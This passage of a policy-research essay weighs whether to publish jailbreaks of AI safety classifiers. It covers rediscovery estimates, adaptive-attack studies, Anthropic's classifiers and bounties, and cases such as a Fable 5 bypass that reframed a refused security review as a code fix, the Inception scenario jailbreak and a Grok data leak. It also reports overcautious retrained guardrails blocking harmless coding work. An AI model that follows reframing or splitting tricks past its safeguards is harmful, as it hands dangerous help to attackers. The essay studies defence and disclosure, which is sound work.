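*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) studied attacks recorded by honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attackers. On average, public flaws with a patch received more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch.

Patches do not always cause attacks. After controlling for time, Arora and colleagues found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, although attacks on public flaws still rose gradually after disclosure. When a patch revealed a previously unknown flaw, attacks rose sharply and then declined.

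This pattern is consistent with attackers learning from patches and advisories as well as from exploits. An unannounced fix to a hosted classifier should not cause the same spike, since attackers would have no patch to study, but publishing the trigger's text might. However, honeypots mainly record attackers who scan large numbers of computers, so they provide little evidence about someone who uses a chatbot to plan a single attack.

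### One flaw among many

The software rates may be a poor guide to classifiers, because a classifier can have a huge number of triggers. Suppose there are $K$ of them, and $m$ attackers each find one at random. The chance that at least one attacker finds the trigger that a researcher has withheld is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^m.$$

If ten attackers each find one working trigger at random out of 1,000, the chance that at least one of them finds the same trigger as a researcher is about 1%. If only ten triggers exist, the chance is about 65%. In both cases, all ten attackers have a working trigger. A low rediscovery rate can therefore mean either that bypasses are hard to find or that they are very common, and keeping a trigger secret protects much less if they are common.

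Attackers do not search at random, and those who run the same code on the same downloadable classifier may find similar triggers, which would raise the rate of rediscovery. The rate also depends on what counts as the same flaw. Two different triggers may exploit one weakness, so it makes sense to count them as one flaw if one fix stops both.

A company that hosts its own classifier can notice repeated attempts to get past it and close the accounts responsible, whereas a software vendor usually cannot see people examining a program on their own computers. Retraining the classifier can also disable a secret trigger by accident. A trigger is therefore unlikely to last 6.9 years on a hosted classifier, although it might on an old downloaded copy.

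### Automated search

The 2017 rediscovery rates predate AI agents that can search for flaws by themselves. *Claudini* (2026) showed that AI agents can devise new methods of attacking language models, mostly by recombining published ones. The agents do much better when they have a library of earlier methods.

Automation weakens the case for keeping a working trigger secret. It lets more people find their own triggers but hardly changes how many can use a published one, since anyone can already paste in a fixed text. In the earlier example with 1,000 would-be attackers, publishing a trigger helped 990 because only ten could find one themselves. If AI agents enable 500 to find one, publication helps only the other 500.

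Publishing a method is riskier, because agents also help people use what they read. The table shows how this could change the numbers in the same example.

| Situation | Could apply the published method | Could find a bypass anyway | Helped by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI agents | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Agents mainly help people apply methods | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Agents help almost as much with finding bypasses | 600 | 550 | 50 |

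These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. But if agents work best when they can build on earlier attacks, each detailed method researchers publish may help attackers produce new attacks. In the React2Shell case, AI helped someone with modest skills apply public research to real targets. Researchers therefore have more reason than before to hold back search code and detailed methods until developers have had time to respond, even if hiding a single trigger achieves less.

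### Tracing a bypass to its source

Investigators could learn more from the jailbreak prompts they already recover from attackers. They could compare each prompt with published papers and public collections of jailbreaks, and report the result even if they find no match. A match would suggest copying, but finding none would not rule it out, since an attacker can rewrite a prompt or apply a general idea from a paper. Researchers who interview former attackers could also ask where the attackers' trainers learned to jailbreak.

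Developers can go further because they have usage records. For each published trigger, they could count the accounts that used it or a close variant for harmful requests before and after publication. Use before publication would point to independent discovery or a leak. Suppose four accounts used a trigger in the month before publication and 204 in the month after, while the number using a similar, unpublished trigger rose from four to six. Publication would probably explain about 198 of the 200 additional accounts. Some would belong to researchers or curious users, so the developer would also need to examine what they asked for.

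A separate experiment could estimate how many triggers there are to find. If two teams search independently and find $n_1$ and $n_2$ triggers, of which $r$ are the same, the total is roughly

$$K \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{r}.$$

If one team finds 40 triggers, the other finds 50 and they have four in common, the estimated total is 500. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) suggested a similar calculation for software but warned against combining very different programs, and the same caution applies to classifiers. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy triggers.

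A single company cannot follow an attacker who moves to another company's model or runs a downloaded one. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), the national security expert Rebecca Hersman proposes a centre where government officials and AI companies could share information about such threats. The centre could combine usage records, recovered prompts and interviews. But if all its findings stayed classified, researchers would still have no better basis for deciding what to publish. It could release yearly counts of misuse cases by whether the bypass came from a research paper, a forum, a private sale, the attacker's own work or an unknown source. These counts could replace some of the guesses in the comparison of attacker-days without revealing any prompts.

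## Does publication lead to stronger classifiers?

Publishing a trigger may be worth some extra misuse if it helps people build classifiers that also stop other attacks. Researchers have used published attacks to show that many defences were much weaker than they seemed, and companies have trained classifiers on known attacks with good results. But a company can usually train its classifier just as well on attacks reported confidentially. Independent researchers depend on published work, although attack methods and test sets have helped them more than triggers that work on a live product.

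### Attacks that exposed weak defences

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had each passed review at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. They picked defences that each illustrated a different idea, and reported the results for every one. By then, nearly all defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. The team still cut the accuracy of every defended classifier far below the published figure, in most cases to that of a classifier with no defence.

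Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the defences' designers had tried, and relied on well-known tools. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that earlier attack papers were partly to blame, because they usually showed only the successful attack and left out how the researchers had found it. They therefore wrote up their reasoning for each defence, starting with their first reading of the paper. A published trigger is also a finished attack, so the designer of the next defence learns little from it about how to look for new ones.

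In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose 12 varied defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed themselves plenty of computing power.

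| Type of defence | Number tested | How often the adapted attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case tested for the other |

The filters are the closest to safety classifiers. At least three of them were trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. But the automated attack had access to each filter's confidence score, which a chatbot's users normally can't see, and these tests mainly concerned prompt injection, so the figures don't measure how often someone could get past a classifier that blocks questions about weapons. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

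Private messages were enough to inform nearly all the designers of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. But nobody could have written to every other researcher who was reading the papers on those defences and might have built on them. Those researchers needed to know that the defences had failed and how to run a better test. Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping their findings and methods private would have been more dangerous than publishing them, because people would have kept deploying defences that only looked strong. This is convincing for findings and methods, but Nasr and colleagues also printed several of the successful triggers, some of them cut short, and the argument does much less to justify that.

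Neither team checked whether the designers went on to build better defences. Tramèr and colleagues published detailed advice on testing, but five years later Nasr and colleagues judged that researchers were testing language-model defences less rigorously than the field had tested defences a decade earlier. Publication revealed the weaknesses both times, but researchers did not apply what had been learned about testing when they moved on to language models.

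### Blocking the relatives of a known attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a developer could repair a defence after seeing a few attacks, because they doubted that anyone could build one that resists every jailbreak. They assumed the developer had seen one successful example of each of six published jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy, covering many different harmful requests, then retrained a filter on the imitations and on harmless conversations.

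They tested the filter on new prompts that used the same six strategies, and on altered versions that an attacker might try after the repair. Averaged over three protected models, retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the test may understate the increase because the harmless training and test conversations came from the same collection.

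Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the team trained the filter on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when the team used all the imitations. A developer with one example and a capable language model can therefore produce most of the training material. A confidential report can supply that example as well as a publication can. Peng and colleagues recommend responsible disclosure and bug bounties to learn of jailbreaks early.

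Peng and colleagues' research benefited from earlier publications. All six strategies were already public, and the harmful requests came from the test set that Zou and colleagues released with their attack in 2023. But Peng and colleagues could have used that test set even if Zou and colleagues had published no suffixes.

The altered attacks were still similar to the ones the filter was trained on. Later work suggests that protection drops quickly for attacks that are less similar. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard on 100 plainly harmful prompts and on 300 disguised versions, made with three kinds of jailbreak it had not been trained on. Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain prompts and a much smaller share of the disguised ones. The three defences in the table that relied on training with known attacks also did very badly once the attackers adapted.

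According to Nasr and colleagues, work on image recognition points to a better approach, in which the developer searches for new attacks throughout training and trains on each one as it appears. This requires a good search method, which a collection of old triggers cannot replace.

Frequent retraining also helps. Piet and colleagues compared a detector they retrained weekly with PromptGuard, a downloadable filter. When both were set to block 1% of harmless requests, PromptGuard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%. The comparison favours their detector because it was trained on data from the same sources as the test, but an unchanging filter is clearly at a disadvantage.

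### How Anthropic's classifiers improved

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of using knowledge of attacks to build a commercial classifier. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate requests and answers to match it. They translated and reworded these examples and applied known jailbreaking techniques to them. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it to write new attacks. Public knowledge clearly contributed, but a description of the technique was enough for this last step.

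Anthropic received 800 applications for the first large test and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. They spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The most successful testers reworded questions to seem harmless, or drew out very long answers that the automatic grader scored highly.

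Well-known published jailbreaks, including many-shot jailbreaking, did not appear among the successful attacks. The classifiers may have learned to stop them, although testers may have found the grader easier to fool. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be released to the public.

Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and used 23.7% more compute. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was too small to distinguish from chance, but the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

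Sharma and colleagues built the test attacks from published jailbreaks, weaknesses found by their own testers, and text transformations such as ciphers. To check that the classifiers had not just memorised their training examples, they set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. The protected model refused over 95% of these attempts. Classifiers that read only the answers did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. One likely reason is that the unfamiliar attacks often made the model write strange answers, which looked suspicious. A classifier that reads only the answer may depend less on having seen the attack before.

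Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout its week-long public challenge in February 2025. The four people who answered all eight questions did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the winners $55,000, described their techniques in general terms and said it would use the findings in later versions.

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to a classifier that evaluates the request and the answer together. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. In the version that Anthropic described for commercial use in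 2026, they found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. This version adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

These counts are too small to show exactly how much the classifiers improved. If the 2026 version had been no better than the old design, testers would have expected to find about 198 × 13/695 ≈ 3.7 vulnerabilities. If each discovery is independent, the chance of finding one or none would be

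$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12.$$

A result this good would therefore happen by chance about one time in eight. The two systems also protected different models. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found some with automated tools and a lot of effort.

Even so, Anthropic found a flaw in its design and replaced the design without anyone having to publish a working jailbreak. Much of what it learned came through private channels. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invite-only programme, which the company kept small so that it could give participants timely feedback. UK AISI, its American counterpart and FAR.AI also tested versions of the new classifiers.

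Other companies may have needed a publication, because few can afford to recruit hundreds of testers. Cunningham and colleagues published an explanation of both weaknesses after the redesign, using harmless examples. A company that still checks requests and answers separately can use this explanation to test its own system without needing the prompts that worked on Anthropic's.

### Fitting a classifier to published attacks

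A developer who trains on published triggers may end up with a classifier that recognises those triggers and little else. Nasr and colleagues warn that public collections of attacks are small, and that defences with near-perfect scores on them are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The Alibaba guard model that Young tested may be an example, since it did far worse on new prompts than on public ones, though the new prompts were also harder.

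How much this matters depends on what attackers do. If a share $c$ of attacks copies published ones, and the classifier blocks a share $b_{\text{pub}}$ of those and $b_{\text{new}}$ of all others, then it blocks

$$B = c\,b_{\text{pub}} + (1 - c)\,b_{\text{new}}$$

of attacks overall. Suppose it blocks 99% of published attacks and 40% of new ones. If 90% of attackers copy, it blocks about 93% of attacks. If only 10% copy, it blocks about 46%.

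Publication gives the developer examples to train on, which raises $b_{\text{pub}}$, but it also gives attackers something to copy, which raises $c$. Blocking a published trigger largely undoes a danger that publication created, so counting this as a benefit of publishing would be misleading. The fair measure is $b_{\text{new}}$, the classifier's performance on attacks that were not in its training data.

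Publishing a trigger also makes it less useful as a test, because a developer may then train on it, perhaps by accident when collecting data from the web. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this in one evaluation of about 7,000 exchanges by using only testers whose attempts had never gone into the training data. This is stricter than holding back some of each tester's prompts, since people tend to reuse their own tricks. An independent body comparing companies' classifiers would need a similar supply of unpublished attacks.

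### What researchers outside the companies use

Academics who build defences cannot collect attacks from a company's traffic. Piet and colleagues thought that such traffic would give the most accurate test of a detector, but privacy restrictions prevented them from using it. They instead used archived copies of a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks, and an existing collection of prompts from online communities. They could not have studied how attacks change over time if people had not posted jailbreaks openly.

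Piet and colleagues' case supports publishing old attacks more than new ones. The jailbreaks dated from 2023, and the dataset came out in 2025. A researcher studying long-term change loses little if triggers are published only after the affected developers have blocked them. Someone testing a defence against the latest attacks loses more, but can often generate new ones by running a published search method on a downloadable model.

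*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did much the same. Its method makes a language model refuse more jailbreaks without retraining it, by strengthening or weakening some of the internal components that pass information between words. The training prompts included some from Zou and colleagues' search method. With only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, the method raised the share of attacks that one downloadable model rejected from 43% to 92%, and with 60 of each, to 97%. Six of the nine kinds of attack in the test were missing from the training data.

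These results suggest that a defence can stop many unfamiliar attacks after training on a few public ones. But Obidov and colleagues changed the model itself, so the result may not apply to a separate classifier. They also used existing kinds of attack, and an attack designed for this defence might do much better.

### An experiment on disclosure

An experiment could measure how publication affects the strength of classifiers. Several teams would build the same type of classifier with the same computing power and the same harmless training data. One group of teams would get no examples of attacks, a second would get examples shared privately by the people who found the attacks, and a third would get the same number of published examples.

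A classifier trained on a given text will be the same whether or not the text is secret, so if publication helps, it must be because more people work on the problem. The third group should therefore have a period, for example six months, in which outsiders can study the published attacks, and should be free to use any new defences or training examples those outsiders produce.

The organisers would then set every classifier to block the same small share of harmless conversations, such as 0.1%, and bring in attackers whose work none of the teams had seen. Half of the attackers would use attacks they had prepared in advance, and the other half would adapt to each classifier. If $S$ is the share of these new attacks that succeed, the two quantities of interest are

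$$S_{\text{none}} - S_{\text{private}} \quad \text{and} \quad S_{\text{private}} - S_{\text{public}}.$$

The benefit of seeing attacks at all is separate from the extra benefit of publishing them. Suppose that new attacks succeed 20% of the time against classifiers built without examples, 12% with private examples and 11% with public ones. Private sharing would then provide eight of the nine percentage points of improvement. Publication would add only one, a small gain for giving every reader a bypass. If the last figure were 4% instead, publication would provide half of the improvement, and the case for it would be much stronger.

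A fourth group could receive written descriptions of the attacks but not the triggers. If its classifiers did as well as the third group's, researchers could publish the general mechanism and keep the triggers private with little harm to defenders.

The organisers should use laboratory classifiers, because publishing triggers for live ones would put people at risk. The organisers would therefore learn how much published attacks help people who are already trying to build a good classifier, but not whether a company would bother to improve its classifier without public pressure.

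## Do developers fix bypasses that are reported privately?

Telling the developer first protects people only if the developer acts before the finder publishes. Research on ordinary software suggests that vendors patch a flaw faster once it is public. The evidence on AI safeguards is limited to scattered cases. Developers closed some bypasses soon after a private report, and in the two clearest successes the bypass also threatened the developer's business. Other finders complain that a company ignored their report, or marked it as resolved without a lasting fix.

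### How disclosure changed software vendors' behaviour

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured how public disclosure affected how quickly vendors released patches. They combined records from CERT/CC, which reports flaws to vendors privately, with records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. They estimated that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely, at any given moment, to patch a flaw it had not yet fixed.

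Statisticians call this likelihood the hazard. In the usual form of such a model, the hazard on day $t$ is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta D(t) + \gamma z},$$

where $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate, $D(t)$ is 0 while the flaw is private and 1 once it is public, and $z$ stands for other features such as severity. Disclosure multiplies the hazard by $e^{\beta}$, here about 2.5. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of patching a private flaw on any day. After 90 days, about 40% of such flaws would still have no patch. If the daily chance were 2.5%, about 10% would.

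Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and that open-source projects responded faster than companies with closed code. Vendors were slower to respond to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. This gives some support to a clearinghouse for jailbreaks, since vendors may take a report more seriously when a known coordinator backs it.

Flaws did not become public at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted how long flaws in the study's data stayed unpatched, and the raw curves seemed to contradict the common belief that publicity speeds up patching. Both results can be right if finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. Private flaws would then get patched sooner on average, even though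 publicity would have sped up each patch.

The study may also understate the effect of a deadline. CERT/CC's practice was to publish 45 days after a report whether or not a patch existed, so many vendors with a private report already knew the flaw would become public. A company that expects permanent silence, for example because the finder has signed a non-disclosure agreement, has less reason to hurry than those vendors had.

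However, the data come from the early 2000s, when a flaw in a vendor's product mostly endangered the vendor's own customers. The people harmed when a safety classifier fails are often not the developer's customers, so they cannot threaten to switch to a competitor. Publicity could therefore affect AI developers less, although a hosted classifier is also easier to fix.

### The report that took Fable 5 offline

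The best-documented report about an AI safeguard had major consequences without anyone publishing the technique first. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 for general use with its strongest safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic told CyberScoop that internal and external testers had attacked Fable 5 for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

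Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work it was supposed to refuse. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read their report and described the experiment in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test whether a patch works. According to Anthropic, the model in one case also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

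The report reached the US government. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards could have given that ability to anyone with an account. Officials who learned within days of the launch that researchers had bypassed the safeguards could reasonably fear that worse would follow, even if the first demonstration was mild. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, doubted that this fear was the officials' only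 reason. He pointed out to CyberScoop that the administration had often weakened export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, reached only into the safety margin, and exposed none of Mythos 5's unusual abilities. It found that several less capable models, including two from competitors, could identify the same flaws when given the same material. All eight models it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

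Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a bypass. She argued, in a passage Willison quoted, that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that nobody could remove this ability from the model without making it worse at repairing code. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Moussouris and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter to the Secretary of Commerce. In her own post, she called on the government to restore defenders' access to both models.

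Fable 5 refused a task in one wording and did much of it in another, which is a bypass in the ordinary sense. Moussouris's objection is more plausible as a claim that Anthropic should never have blocked the task. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports that claim for the examples in the report, but it cannot show what the same wording would have produced on code whose flaws only the strongest models can find.

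The technique was not a universal trigger either, since it unlocked only one kind of task and the researchers needed several manual steps to get a useful result.

Anthropic worked with the government on a retrained classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The remaining cases may give an attacker some information, but Anthropic judges it too little to help. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

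The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic thus accepted more inconvenience for ordinary users to stop something it did not consider dangerous. In July, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in the way of defenders while flaws remain in the code.

### Whether the episode encourages reporting

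A finder could conclude from these events that reporting to the government gets results. The dispute took less than three weeks and ended with a new classifier and Anthropic's open programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks. A researcher whose emails to a company go unanswered might now try an official instead. Anthropic has not said publicly whether Amazon told it about the technique before the government learned of it. If finders go to officials first, a developer could lose the chance to fix a minor problem quietly before it becomes political.

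Other finders may draw the opposite conclusion, because many people who are good at finding bypasses use these models for their own security work, and a report about a minor weakness could leave them and everyone else without the tool for weeks. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so a report sent only to the company may still reach officials. Amazon itself lost out, since it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud.

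Nobody has surveyed finders, so it is unknown which effect is larger. The deterrent would be weaker if governments and developers agreed in advance how serious a bypass must be before anyone restricts a model, because finders could then estimate what a report would lead to. Enabling such an agreement is one purpose of Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

### Reports that seem to have gone nowhere

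In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say he received only an automated reply.

This failure was far more dangerous than anything in Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, and xAI appears to have done far less about it. But xAI may have fixed the problem without telling Barton-Cooper, since a developer can add an emailed prompt to its training data the same day and never reply. His experience shows that xAI communicated badly with him. Only a later test of the same prompt could show whether the jailbreak still worked.

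Such a test exists for another report about xAI's Grok. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company Adversa made Grok send a user's chats and personal information to an attacker. xAI learned of the attack in June 2026, and Grok was still leaking data when journalists wrote about it in August. The attack steals data rather than getting forbidden answers past a safety classifier, so it is the kind of ordinary security flaw that companies usually take most seriously. This case and xAI's silence towards Zhang and colleagues suggest that the company had a general problem handling reports.

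Anthropic has faced similar complaints. The Spokesman-Review reported that the security company LayerX had told Anthropic weeks earlier about a loophole that could help hackers use Claude to attack a network, and that it was still open. The newspaper said one possible reason was that closing the loophole might stop companies from using Claude to defend their networks.

Private reports sometimes lead to fixes. In August 2026, Willison described how researchers had recovered the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies send encrypted records of this reasoning to users' software, and the researchers used a jailbroken weaker model to read a stronger model's records. The companies acknowledged the private report, and the attacks stopped working. They had an obvious reason to act, since competitors could use the recovered reasoning to train their own models.

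### The Inception dispute

The longest-running complaint concerns Inception, a jailbreak that relies on imaginary scenarios. David Kuzsmar reported it to the CERT Coordination Center. The centre told Anthropic in March 2025 and published a note on Inception and another jailbreak that April. It rated Inception low in severity on its own but worried that it worked on so many services. The centre listed Anthropic's status as "unknown" and had received no statement from the company. DeepSeek replied that this was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in its architecture, and promised to keep improving its model's protection.

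In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gave the finder's account. In July, he and collaborators at Carnegie Mellon's CERT had described seven ways to jailbreak language models, which produced recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium. Two of the seven worked on Claude. He says he reported them to Anthropic, which marked them as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, he tried the Inception jailbreak again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. He argues that even the simplest blocklist would have caught them, and says that Anthropic has not answered his messages.

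If he is right, Anthropic did not block the text he reported, which is the easiest thing a developer can do with it. But the claim rests on his own test. Somebody independent should repeat the test with the original prompts and record the version of Claude and how useful the answers were.

"Resolved" may have meant only that Anthropic had closed the report. Or Anthropic may have fixed the version of Claude in use at the time and then lost the fix when it trained a new one, because a new model does not automatically refuse everything its predecessor refused. A developer can guard against this by keeping every reported prompt and testing each new model on all of them before release. Software companies routinely run similar tests for old bugs.

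The dispute may also have little to do with safety classifiers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are not designed to cover petrol bombs or methamphetamine, so protection on those subjects would depend mainly on Claude's own refusals. The advice on uranium is more serious, but its importance depends on how detailed it was.

This case gives little support to people who favour publication. CERT/CC's description of Inception had been public for about a year and a half by the time of the finder's test. If the jailbreak still worked, neither the private report nor the publication had produced a lasting fix. CERT/CC did not publish complete prompts, and supporters of full disclosure could argue that publishing them would have embarrassed the companies into acting. But it would also have given every reader a jailbreak that kept working for all that time.

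| Report | Developer | What the developer is known to have done | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's technique for Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Retrained a classifier while the model was under export controls | Blocked in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's own figure |
| Recovery of hidden reasoning, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Acknowledged the report | Stopped working |
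| Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak, October 2025 | xAI | Sent an automated reply | Unknown |
| Adversa's data theft from Grok, June 2026 | xAI | Unknown | Still working in August |
| LayerX's loophole | Anthropic | Unknown | Still open weeks later |
| Inception, March 2025 | Anthropic, among others | Marked it as resolved, according to the finder | Still working in late 2026, according to the finder |

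These cases cannot show how often private reports succeed, because ignored reports are more likely to make the news than quick, quiet fixes. Non-disclosure agreements also hide many successes and failures. The cases do show that severity alone does not determine how a developer responds. Anthropic retrained a classifier against a technique it considered minor, while Barton-Cooper received an automated email in response to evidence about a chemical weapon.

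### Why a developer might leave a bypass open

A simple calculation explains part of this pattern. Let $C$ be what a fix costs the developer, including the harmless requests it will block. Let $L$ be the loss that the developer itself expects from misuse if it does nothing, $q$ the chance that the public learns of the unfixed bypass, and $R$ the damage that this publicity would do. A developer that considers only its own interests will fix the bypass if

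$$L + qR > C.$$

Suppose a fix costs \$500,000, the developer expects to lose \$100,000 from misuse without it, and bad publicity would cost another \$2 million. If the finder has signed a non-disclosure agreement and the chance of publicity, $q$, is 5%, doing nothing costs an expected \$200,000, so the developer leaves the bypass open. If the finder has set a publication date and $q$ is 90%, doing nothing costs an expected \$1.9 million, so the developer fixes it. With these invented numbers, the developer acts once $q$ exceeds 20%.

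Harm to strangers adds to $L$ only if the developer expects it to lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, or if people at the company care about it for its own sake, as they often do. Theft of a model's reasoning hurts the developer directly, so $L$ is large. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic could not sell its newest model until it had satisfied the government, so almost any fix would have been worth the cost. A deadline puts little pressure on a company that does not mind bad publicity, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' two-month offer had no visible effect on xAI.

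**Liability** for misuse gives developers a financial reason to fix bypasses, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry more that fear of negligence claims will keep companies from acknowledging reports. To show that companies care about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI backed away from it after public criticism. The testimony shows that liability mattered to OpenAI, but it is little evidence of how its staff treat reports. A report that a company ignored could also look worse in court than one it acted on. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a better reason for a company not to invite reports than to ignore the ones it receives.

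A company's concern for its reputation can also work against a finder, since a company that confirms a universal jailbreak can no longer claim that its model withstood outside testing. Outside ratings could reverse this incentive if they rewarded companies for handling reports well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, looked at disclosure and bug bounties in its summer 2026 index. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a D-. These grades cover much more than the treatment of reports, so a company could improve its grade without responding to any.

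The most defensible reason to delay a fix is the risk of false positives. Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same work, as the LayerX and Fable 5 cases show, and a developer may decide that blocking it would do more harm than good. That decision can be correct, but the developer should tell the person who reported the bypass. Someone who hears nothing can't tell whether the developer decided against a fix or ignored the report, and is more likely to publish in frustration.

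A lasting fix may also be hard. The CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak that users could start through either the chatbot's search function or direct prompts, so fixing one route would have left the other open. Older models that remain available are another problem. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) reports that three older Claude models, still available to developers, produced explicit sexual content against Anthropic's rules, and that the researcher who reported this seems to have received no real answer. Two of the three were also sold through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Anthropic could reasonably give sexual content a lower priority than weapons, but the same gap would be serious if an old model without the newest classifiers could help with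 something dangerous.

### Measuring times to fix

Developers already hold most of the data needed to show whether they fix privately reported bypasses. For each one, they could publish the severity, whether the finder set a deadline, and the dates on which they received the report, confirmed it and deployed a fix, all without revealing any prompts. An outside tester would need to check the fixes and retry the original prompts on each new model. It would then be easy to confirm or dismiss the finder's complaint about Inception.

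The figures must include bypasses that the developer has not yet fixed. Suppose a company receives reports of ten bypasses, fixes six in ten days each and leaves the other four open for at least 100 days. If it publishes only the average time for completed fixes, the figure will be ten days, even though 40% of the bypasses were still open after more than three months. The type of analysis Arora and colleagues used avoids this problem because it counts an unpatched flaw for as long as it stays unpatched.

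To learn how deadlines affect whether developers fix bypasses, researchers would have to compare similar reports with and without one. Finders who set deadlines probably differ from those who do not, and may report more serious bypasses. A clearinghouse could solve this by assigning deadlines at random. It would send half of the reports to the developer with a notice that an advisory will appear in 30 days, and the other half with no publication date. It could limit the experiment to low- or medium-severity bypasses, and every advisory would leave out the working trigger.

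Such an experiment could be fairly small. If $\text{HR}$ is the factor by which a deadline multiplies the daily chance of a fix, the number of completed fixes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

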